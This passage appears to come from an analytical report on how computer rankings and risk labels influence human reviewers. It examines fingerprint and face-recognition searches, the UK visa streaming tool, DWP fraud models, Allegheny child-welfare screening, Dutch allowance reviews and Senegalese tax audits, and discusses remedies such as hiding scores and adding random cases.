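These differences are not significant, though a modest effect is possible. Examiners missed 26.2% of the matches listed first and 28.6% of those listed lower, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 6 percentage points. The later experiment found no significant effect either (p = 0.88).

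Dror and Wertheim nevertheless conclude that a low position increases missed matches, because they found an effect among quick comparisons. Their statistical model predicts the odds of a miss from the time spent, t:

log odds of a miss, match in first place = 0.62 − 0.31 × ln(t)

log odds of a miss, match lower down = 1.97 − 0.59 × ln(t)

If t is in seconds, which fits the average miss rate, the model predicts that an examiner who spends ten seconds on the match has a 48% chance of missing it when it is listed first and a 65% chance when it is lower down. At one minute, the chances are 34% and 39%. They are equal at a little over two minutes, and by five minutes the examiner is more likely to miss a match listed first (24% compared with 20%).

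This analysis is weaker than the overall comparison because the researchers assigned the positions but the examiners chose how long to look. The two groups of quick comparisons can therefore differ in more than position. For example, an examiner who looks for ten seconds may be recognizing an obvious match if the candidate is first on the list, but dismissing the candidate if it is fifteenth.

The experiment also leaves out the most direct way rank can cause a miss. Its examiners had to compare every candidate, but in an office that checks only the first five, nobody would look at a match in fifteenth place.

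### False identifications

Examiners wrongly declared a match 49 times, in 0.09% of all comparisons, and these errors clustered in the first two places on the list. In 37 of these errors, the examiner marked more than one candidate as a match. At most one can be right, so the likely cause was a double click or pressing the wrong button. The other 12 errors were also concentrated near the top.

One would expect this pattern if examiners trust the computer's first choice too much, but also if they ignore the order completely, because the wrong candidates near the top are the ones that most resemble the mark.

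Dror and Wertheim answer that if similarity alone caused the false identifications, they would occur only on lists without the true match, yet some occurred on lists that contained it. But a poor mark can look more like a stranger's print than like another impression of the finger that left it. They also point out that in all four such cases on the 20-candidate lists, the true match was further down than the candidate wrongly identified. However, all four were among the probable misclicks, where the examiner had marked at least one other candidate on the same list, possibly the right one.

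The error rate is a poor guide to real searches. The researchers drew their candidates from a database of just over 3,000 people, and police databases can hold tens of millions. Suppose one unrelated print in ten million resembles a given mark closely enough to fool an examiner. A search of 30,000 prints would turn up such a look-alike about once in 330 searches, while a search of 100 million prints would turn up about ten on average. A strong resemblance in the top-ranked candidate is therefore weaker evidence when the database is larger.

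This contributed to the FBI wrongly identifying Brandon Mayfield in 2004 as the source of a fingerprint in the Madrid bombing investigation. In a report published by NIST, a working group recommends that examiners consider a higher threshold for declaring a match when the candidate comes from a database search.

### When the order is random

Dror and Wertheim ran two more experiments of the same size, in which they also changed the scores on the screen. Spreading the scores further apart had no significant overall effect on missed matches in either experiment. In the last experiment, examiners did spend longer on candidates with higher scores.

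In some lists, the researchers also randomly shuffled the candidates among the ranks and scores. In the first experiment, this raised the odds of missing the match by nearly half (p = 0.004). Examiners missed 24.8% of all matches. If half of the lists were shuffled, they missed about 21% with the computer's order and 28% with a random one. The researchers found no such effect in the second experiment (p = 0.57).

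The first of these results suggests that the computer's order helps examiners find matches. It doesn't show what would happen if a laboratory openly shuffled its lists, because these examiners still saw ranks and scores that they had no reason to think were meaningless.

In the first of these experiments, false identifications again clustered near the top of the list. Since some of the lists were scrambled, this is somewhat better evidence that position itself matters. But there were only 31 errors, too few for the researchers to analyse the scrambled lists separately.

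### Shuffling the list and what it costs

Laboratories could remove the scores and show the candidates in random order. An examiner would then have no reason to favour the first candidate or neglect the last. Dror and Wertheim note that this would be easy to program, but they think it is far from clear that laboratories should do it, because rank may help examiners more than it misleads them.

The cost depends on how much of the list examiners read. Here are three ways of handling the 1,000 searches from earlier, assuming that examiners stop when they find a match and always recognise it:

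| Rule | Comparisons | Matches found |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list, first five candidates only | about 3,900 | 288 |
| Ranked list, all 20 candidates | 14,450 | 300 |
| Shuffled list, all 20 candidates | 17,150 | 300 |

Shuffling adds about a fifth to the work of an office that already reads whole lists, because most of that work goes into the 700 lists without a match, which take 20 comparisons each in any order. An office that reads only five candidates per list would have to read all 20 if it shuffled, because a random five would contain only a quarter of the matches. It would do more than four times as many comparisons and find 12 more matches.

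Shuffling is meant to help examiners recognise more of the matches they look at. The table leaves out this benefit, which is at most a few percentage points on Dror and Wertheim's overall figures.

The working group in the NIST report said in 2012 that it could make no recommendation on hiding ranks and scores, because it was unclear whether knowing them helps or hinders examiners. It asked only that examiners understand what the numbers mean. In 2023 the Dutch national police, whose biometric database Riemen manages, still showed examiners the scores but were considering removing them and shuffling the list. Gibb and Riemen call for more research first.

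### Other safeguards in the Dutch system

The Dutch police have adopted several other protections against bias. Examiners must finish analysing the mark before they see a candidate's print, they can't see the candidate's name, and they don't work on cases from their own region.

If an examiner finds a match on the list, two others independently compare the mark with that one print. They don't need the list for this, so the candidate's rank can't influence them. But a case reaches them only after a colleague has found a match, so they can infer from its arrival that somebody thinks the prints agree. If the two disagree, three more examiners can take over.

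If the examiner finds no match, the system searches again using ridge points that the examiner has corrected by hand. If that also fails, another examiner repeats the process. Searching again addresses a misleading list more directly than shuffling it does, because more accurate ridge points can move the true match up the list or add it if it was missing. Examiners can still use rank to save time, but each new search gives them another ranked list that may mislead them.

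### Faces with confidence scores

Police also search databases for faces from surveillance footage, and the software returns a similar list of candidates. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether confidence scores influence the person who reviews the list. Their participants were 149 US adults recruited through Prolific, not trained examiners.

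Participants saw a picture of an armed robber and three candidate faces, each with a confidence score (98, 90 or 84). The researchers had randomly assigned the scores to the faces. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the robber on a scale from 1 to 7, then chose one of the three or "none of them". All three candidates were presumably innocent people who looked like the robber, so choosing any of them was an error.

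| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The ratings rose with the score, which looks like anchoring on a displayed prediction. But the 110 participants who picked a candidate chose each of the three about equally often. A moderate effect could have gone unnoticed with so few people, because the 95% confidence interval for the top candidate's share runs from about 26% to 43%.

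Even the effect on the ratings may come from the order of the candidates rather than their scores, because the first candidate always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Varying the order of the scores between participants would have separated the two explanations. Many participants also seem to have paid little attention. When asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, 128 of the 149 made at least two mistakes, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis.

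In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. Of the 84 participants who identified someone, 51% chose the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, 26% the one who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the robbery and 23% the one who had supposedly served in the military. The biographical details therefore influenced the choice more clearly than the scores did. However, the faces were White in the first task and Black in the second, and most participants were White, so the difference could also arise because people find it harder to recognise faces of another race.

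Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores and randomising the order of the candidates, or revealing the scores only after the reviewer has recorded a decision and documenting any change to that decision. Their experiment can't show how many matches reviewers would miss as a result, because the perpetrator was never among the candidates.

Trained examiners might react differently, and Stewart and Kukucka cite some evidence that professionals are more cautious about declaring a match. But many real users have no training either. According to US government figures they cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

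## Visa, benefit and tax files sent to officials with or without a risk label

Visa offices, like police laboratories, have to decide whether reviewers should see a computer's rating. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office's "streaming tool" labelled visa applications green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk, and the officers who decided the applications saw the label.

*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes how this worked at two visa centres. David Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who inspects the Home Office's work. The tool asked yes-or-no questions about each applicant. The Home Office updated it with records of immigration abuses, such as visitors breaking their visa conditions, and with feedback from its decision makers.

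### What the colour changed

The label determined how many applications an officer was expected to decide in a day. The table shows the targets for visit visas in Croydon and the outcomes there in January and February 2017. The minutes are based on a 7.4-hour working day.

| Label | Daily target | Minutes per decision | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 3.6% |
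| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 51.4% |

Amber and red applications also required more checks. Officers might verify documents, look into earlier trips, phone an employer or interview the applicant's sponsor in the UK. The label didn't guarantee that these checks were done. In one amber case from Croydon, the officer's notes recorded a completed second-level check, but the Home Office later admitted that nobody had done it.

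Managers had to review decisions that went against the label, such as a refused green application or a visa issued on a red one. There were more than 3,600 of these in the two months, or about 17 per working day for each of Croydon's five managers. Because going against the label made work for a manager, officers had a reason to follow it even when they didn't believe it.

### The inspector's warning about confirmation bias

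Bolt warned that officers might unconsciously look for evidence that fitted the label and give too little weight to evidence against it. He called this confirmation bias and saw a risk that the tool would become "a de facto decision-making tool".

He was particularly worried about green applications. An officer had about six minutes to find a problem with one, and if the officer issued the visa, no manager had to check the decision. Such decisions made up about 13,000 of the 23,600 in the table. Officers therefore had little chance to discover that a green label was wrong, so the low refusal rate for green applications doesn't show that the label was usually right.

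The gap between the refusal rates for green and red applications doesn't prove confirmation bias either. If the tool could recognise weak applications at all, fair officers would also refuse more of the red ones. Officers often overruled the label, issuing visas on nearly half of the red applications. Among people applying to settle in the UK, Croydon approved a larger share of red applications (72%) than of amber ones (62.5%), though Bolt doesn't say how many applications these percentages are based on.

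His interview evidence is also mixed. Some staff told inspectors that the label was usually right but that they treated it only as a guide. Yet when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers seemed to cite the label in defence.

Someone in Croydon mistakenly deleted one question from the tool for a time, and some applications that would normally have been green came out amber. This made a better test possible. Comparing their refusal rate with that of similar applications from before the deletion would have shown the effect of the changed label, though it would not have separated the effect of suspicion from that of the extra checks. Bolt mentions the episode only because it caused additional work.

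### The challenge in court

In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and law, represented the charity.

*Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) reports that a ministerial authorisation allowed the Home Office to examine some applications more rigorously because of the applicant's nationality, which equality law would otherwise forbid. The Home Office acknowledged that nationality was one of the factors in the tool. The claimants argued that the tool's label influenced decisions through confirmation bias, as well as selecting applications for closer examination. They cited Bolt as having found that the tool had become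 a de facto decision-making tool, although he had written only that there was a risk of this.

On 3 August 2020, the Home Office replied that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. It planned to finish the redesign by 30 October, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. The redesign would consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality", according to the claimants' barristers in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The Home Office did not accept the allegations, as EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* records. It withdrew the tool before any judge had ruled on them, so the case did not establish whether the labels had biased anyone.

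### How a label can produce its own evidence

The claimants also objected to the data behind the labels. The Home Office kept a list of nationalities it considered high risk, and Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* states that applicants with those nationalities automatically received a red label. A nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events". According to UK Human Rights Blog, these included refused visa applications, so when officers refused red-labelled applicants, the refusals could help keep that nationality on the list.

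Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries. In each group, 100 clearly don't qualify and 200 are borderline. The tool labels everyone from the first country red and everyone from the second green. Officers refuse all those who clearly don't qualify, along with 60% of the borderline applicants labelled red and 10% of those labelled green. The refusal rates are then

first country: (100 + 0.6 × 200) / 1,000 = 22%

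second country: (100 + 0.1 × 200) / 1,000 = 12%

The two groups were identical, but if the tool gives a red label to any nationality with a refusal rate above 15%, both countries keep their labels the following year, and the figures seem to justify this. If the labels had been swapped at the start, the figures would have seemed to justify those instead.

The same thing can happen even if officers judge every application fairly. Suppose 50 applicants from each country submit a forged bank statement, and officers verify the documents of 80% of applicants from the country rated red but only 10% from the country rated green. They will find 40 forgeries from the red-rated country and five from the green-rated one. Hiding the label from the officer who decides would not correct this if the label still determines who gets checked.

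Data on what visitors do after arrival are less vulnerable to this problem. They could even correct a wrong label, because if officers admit only the strongest applicants from the first country, its visitors should break the rules less often than those from the second. The Home Office also used such data, so the strength of the loop depended on how much weight the department gave to refusals.

### Benefit staff who don't see the rating

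The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, treats its staff differently. People who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance on their first payment. A machine-learning model picks out requests that look fraudulent, and an employee reviews them.

According to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025), the employee who reviews a referred request receives no risk rating and doesn't learn that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes requests from a control group into the queue, "to mitigate against human bias". Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* gives a similar account of a DWP system in which caseworkers don't see the risk score and receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases.

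The control group also lets DWP measure how well the model works. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample in 2024–25. DWP calculated this by comparing staff decisions on flagged and randomly selected requests. If staff had known which requests were flagged, they might have rejected more of them out of suspicion, making the model look better than it was. Hiding the source largely prevents this, unless staff learn to recognise the kind of request the model usually picks. The figure depends on human decisions, so it doesn't show how many of the rejected requests were fraudulent.

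The selection can be unfair even when officials don't see the rating. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal DWP analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. If a model refers people from one group more often, more of them have to wait for a review, even if the reviewer treats them fairly.

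### Child-welfare investigators who don't see the score

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The screener sees a score for how likely it is that the authorities will eventually have to remove the child from home. At the highest scores, the county must investigate. In other cases, the screener weighs the score with other information. The county does not share the score with staff outside call screening, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

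Investigators who may visit the family do not see the score, so that it doesn't bias them, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. Another argument for hiding it is that the score is about the child's long-term future, while an investigator has to find out whether the child is safe now and whether the report is true. An investigator could easily mistake a high score for an answer to either question.

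This separation also made the tool easier to evaluate. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that a larger share of the children the county investigated needed further help after it introduced the tool. The evaluation counted a child as needing help if the county opened a case or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. Investigators and their supervisors didn't know the scores, so they can't have opened more cases just because a score was high. The county concludes that the tool changed which families were investigated.

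Investigators can still infer something from being sent a case. If a report describes only a slightly untidy home but the county sends someone anyway, an experienced investigator may guess that the score was in the range that requires an investigation. Hiding the score can't prevent that guess unless screeners also send out some mild reports for other reasons.

It also doesn't fully remove the feedback loop. The score predicts removals from home, and an investigation makes a removal more likely because it gives the county a chance to find a reason for one. A family that the county investigates because of its score can therefore be counted as a correct prediction more easily than an identical family that nobody visits.

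### Dutch benefit files and unexplained suspicion

Officials can be told that a file is suspicious without learning why. In the Netherlands, Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that pays childcare and rent allowances, used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019. Every month, it sent the applications with the highest risk scores to staff for manual review, and new applicants received no money until the review was over. Staff reduced or stopped the allowance in 60–70% of the nearly 93,000 applications selected this way. These figures come from the agency's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of whether staff treated these applicants more harshly than others.

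The study covers what staff did with the files, but not what they knew about why each one was selected. This matters because a reviewer can test a specific suspicion. If told that a parent's declared childcare hours may not match the nursery's records, a reviewer can compare the two and clear the parent if the hours agree. With only a high-risk label, the reviewer has no specific suspicion to rule out and may keep looking until they find something.

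Under the Dutch childcare allowance rules, a suspicious reviewer could often find grounds to act against parents without finding fraud. Staff applied the law strictly until the end of 2019, according to a government letter to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette service. They could stop the allowance and demand the money back if some information was missing, or if parents had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution.

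The model was supposed to find applications with a high risk of error. Dienst Toeslagen quotes a parliamentary inquiry which found that, in practice, people confused this with a high risk of fraud. How people read the "high risk" label can change how they treat a parent, since one who filled in a form wrongly needs help and one who lied may deserve a penalty.

Dienst Toeslagen compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks, each group split evenly between childcare and rent. It found no signs of harsher treatment in the model's cases. Staff even phoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of those cases, compared with 83 of the others.

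This is weak evidence that being flagged by the model had no effect. The comparison files also counted as high risk, either because the allowance was large or because an official had earlier marked the applicant for checking. The study therefore had no files that were free of suspicion and could only compare files that were suspect for different reasons. The agency also later concluded that the comparison group for rent was unsuitable, since many of those files had received no new manual review.

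Another problem is that the agency chose equal numbers of files with each outcome: 100 where staff had stopped the allowance, 100 where they had left it unchanged, and so on. This allows a comparison of the steps that led to each outcome. But the study can't show whether staff stopped more allowances because the model had selected them, since the agency fixed the number of stopped allowances in advance.

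The clearest difference was in a mark called "afwijkend behandelen" (deviating treatment), which staff could add after a review. It sent every later change or new application from that person to manual review. The agency had no firm rules for when to use it. In the childcare files, staff added the mark in 39% of the model's cases and 31% of the others, but these averages combine outcomes that differed greatly. Each figure below is out of 100 files.

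| Outcome of the review | Marked, model's cases | Marked, comparison cases |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance stopped | 91 | 51 |
| Cut by 45% or more | 49 | 24 |
| Cut by less than 45% | 26 | 20 |
| Unchanged | 3 | 27 |
| Raised | 7 | 20 |

Staff marked people in only three of 100 cases where the review left the allowance unchanged, far fewer than in the comparison group. If staff had stayed suspicious of people because the model selected them, they would probably have marked many more. So they seem to have based the mark largely on what the review found.

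Missing replies may explain part of the high figure for stopped allowances, even if staff were no more suspicious of the model's cases. Among stopped allowances, 88 of the model's 100 cases involved people who had not fully answered a letter asking for information, compared with 53 in the comparison group. The agency says staff could use the mark to stop people undoing the result of a review, for example after a stopped payment.

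The mark could create a version of the visa loop for an individual, because one bad review led to further reviews. But the next time, staff asked for new evidence in only seven of the 233 marked cases from the model and none of the 186 others.

### Tax audits that inspectors did not choose

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Senegal's annual tax audit programme. Inspectors selected half of the cases in their usual way, and a risk-scoring algorithm with transparent rules selected the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm had selected, and those audits detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective.

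The gap in completed audits appears to be more reliable than the gap in evasion. In another version of the abstract, Bachas and colleagues put the gap in completed audits at 18 points but the gap in evasion at 89%. An earlier abstract by Brockmeyer reports that both kinds of audit detected similar amounts. The total evasion detected may depend heavily on how the researchers treat a few very large cases.

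Inspectors who had helped to choose half of the programme knew which firms they had picked, so they could tell that the algorithm had chosen the others even if the files carried no label. They may therefore have skipped some audits because they were reluctant to follow the algorithm, much as radiologists may have discounted flags that only an AI had raised. Brockmeyer notes that observable differences between the cases can't explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits.

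Inspectors may also have had information that the researchers could not observe. An inspector who has dealt with local firms for years may know that one keeps two sets of books, or that another has closed and has nothing left to audit. In that case, skipping some of the algorithm's choices would be good judgement. According to Brockmeyer, the audits selected by the algorithm were faster and needed fewer staff. They may have been simpler, or inspectors may have put less work into them.

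These explanations affect how the 47% should be interpreted. As with cancers that only an AI has flagged, evasion is found only if someone follows up the case. If inspectors neglected the algorithm's cases, its choices would look poor even if the firms it chose evade just as much tax. Officials who distrust the algorithm could therefore produce data against it, much as officials who trusted the visa tool's label could produce data that supported it.

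A further experiment could separate the quality of the choices from the inspectors' reaction to them. Researchers could take cases that both the inspectors and the algorithm would have selected, and tell a different team that the inspectors or the algorithm had chosen them, deciding at random which to name. Any difference in completed audits would come from what the team believed about the source.

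### Putting random cases in the queue

Random cases, like those in the DWP queue, weaken what a reviewer can infer from a file's arrival. Suppose 12% of the requests a model flags are fraudulent, compared with 4% of requests in general, which matches DWP's ratio of three to one. If a share s of the queue is random, then

chance that a file is fraudulent = s × 4% + (1 − s) × 12%

With no random files in the queue, the chance that a file is fraudulent is 12%. It falls to 10.4% if a fifth of the files are random, and to 8% if half are. So a few random files make little difference to a reviewer who knows how often the model is right, but they matter more to one who overestimates its accuracy. A reviewer who believes that 80% of flagged requests are fraudulent should expect fraud in only 42% of a queue that is half random.

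Adding random files makes reviewers less suspicious only if they know about the files or notice that many of their cases are harmless. A manager who adds the files secretly can still use them to measure the model.

Officials can also use random files to test how a label affects reviewers. Suppose the Home Office had taken a random set of visa applications and labelled half of them red by lottery, leaving the rest unlabelled. If officers refused 9% of the labelled applications and 4% of the others, the label would account for the difference of five percentage points, because only chance decided which applications received it. To separate the effect of suspicion from that of longer checks, officers would have to spend the same time and follow the same steps on both halves. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 380 applications in each half.

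DWP's control group tests the model, but it can't measure how a risk label affects staff, because they see no label on either kind of request. An agency that wants to measure both has to compromise, because the more openly it tells staff about false labels, the less they will trust any label and the less bias it can observe.

Officers' decisions on the random half without a label would also show how often applicants of each nationality fail to qualify when no colour has influenced the result. Updating the tool with these decisions alone would break the loop in the earlier example.

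The price is fewer detections. In the example, 1,000 flagged requests contain 120 fraudulent ones. If 200 random requests replace some of them, the expected number is

800 × 12% + 200 × 4% = 104

That is a loss of 16, or 13%. The loss would be smaller if the agency dropped the flagged requests with the lowest scores, since fewer of those are fraudulent. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a DWP letter that puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. At roughly £700 each, 16 missed requests might cost only about £11,000.

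Random selection can also harm the people chosen. Of the 200 in this example, 192 have done nothing wrong, and each may have to wait longer for money they need soon. The harm depends on the review. A few questions and a short delay may be acceptable, but under the old Dutch rules, a family chosen at random could have had its childcare allowance stopped because one document was missing.
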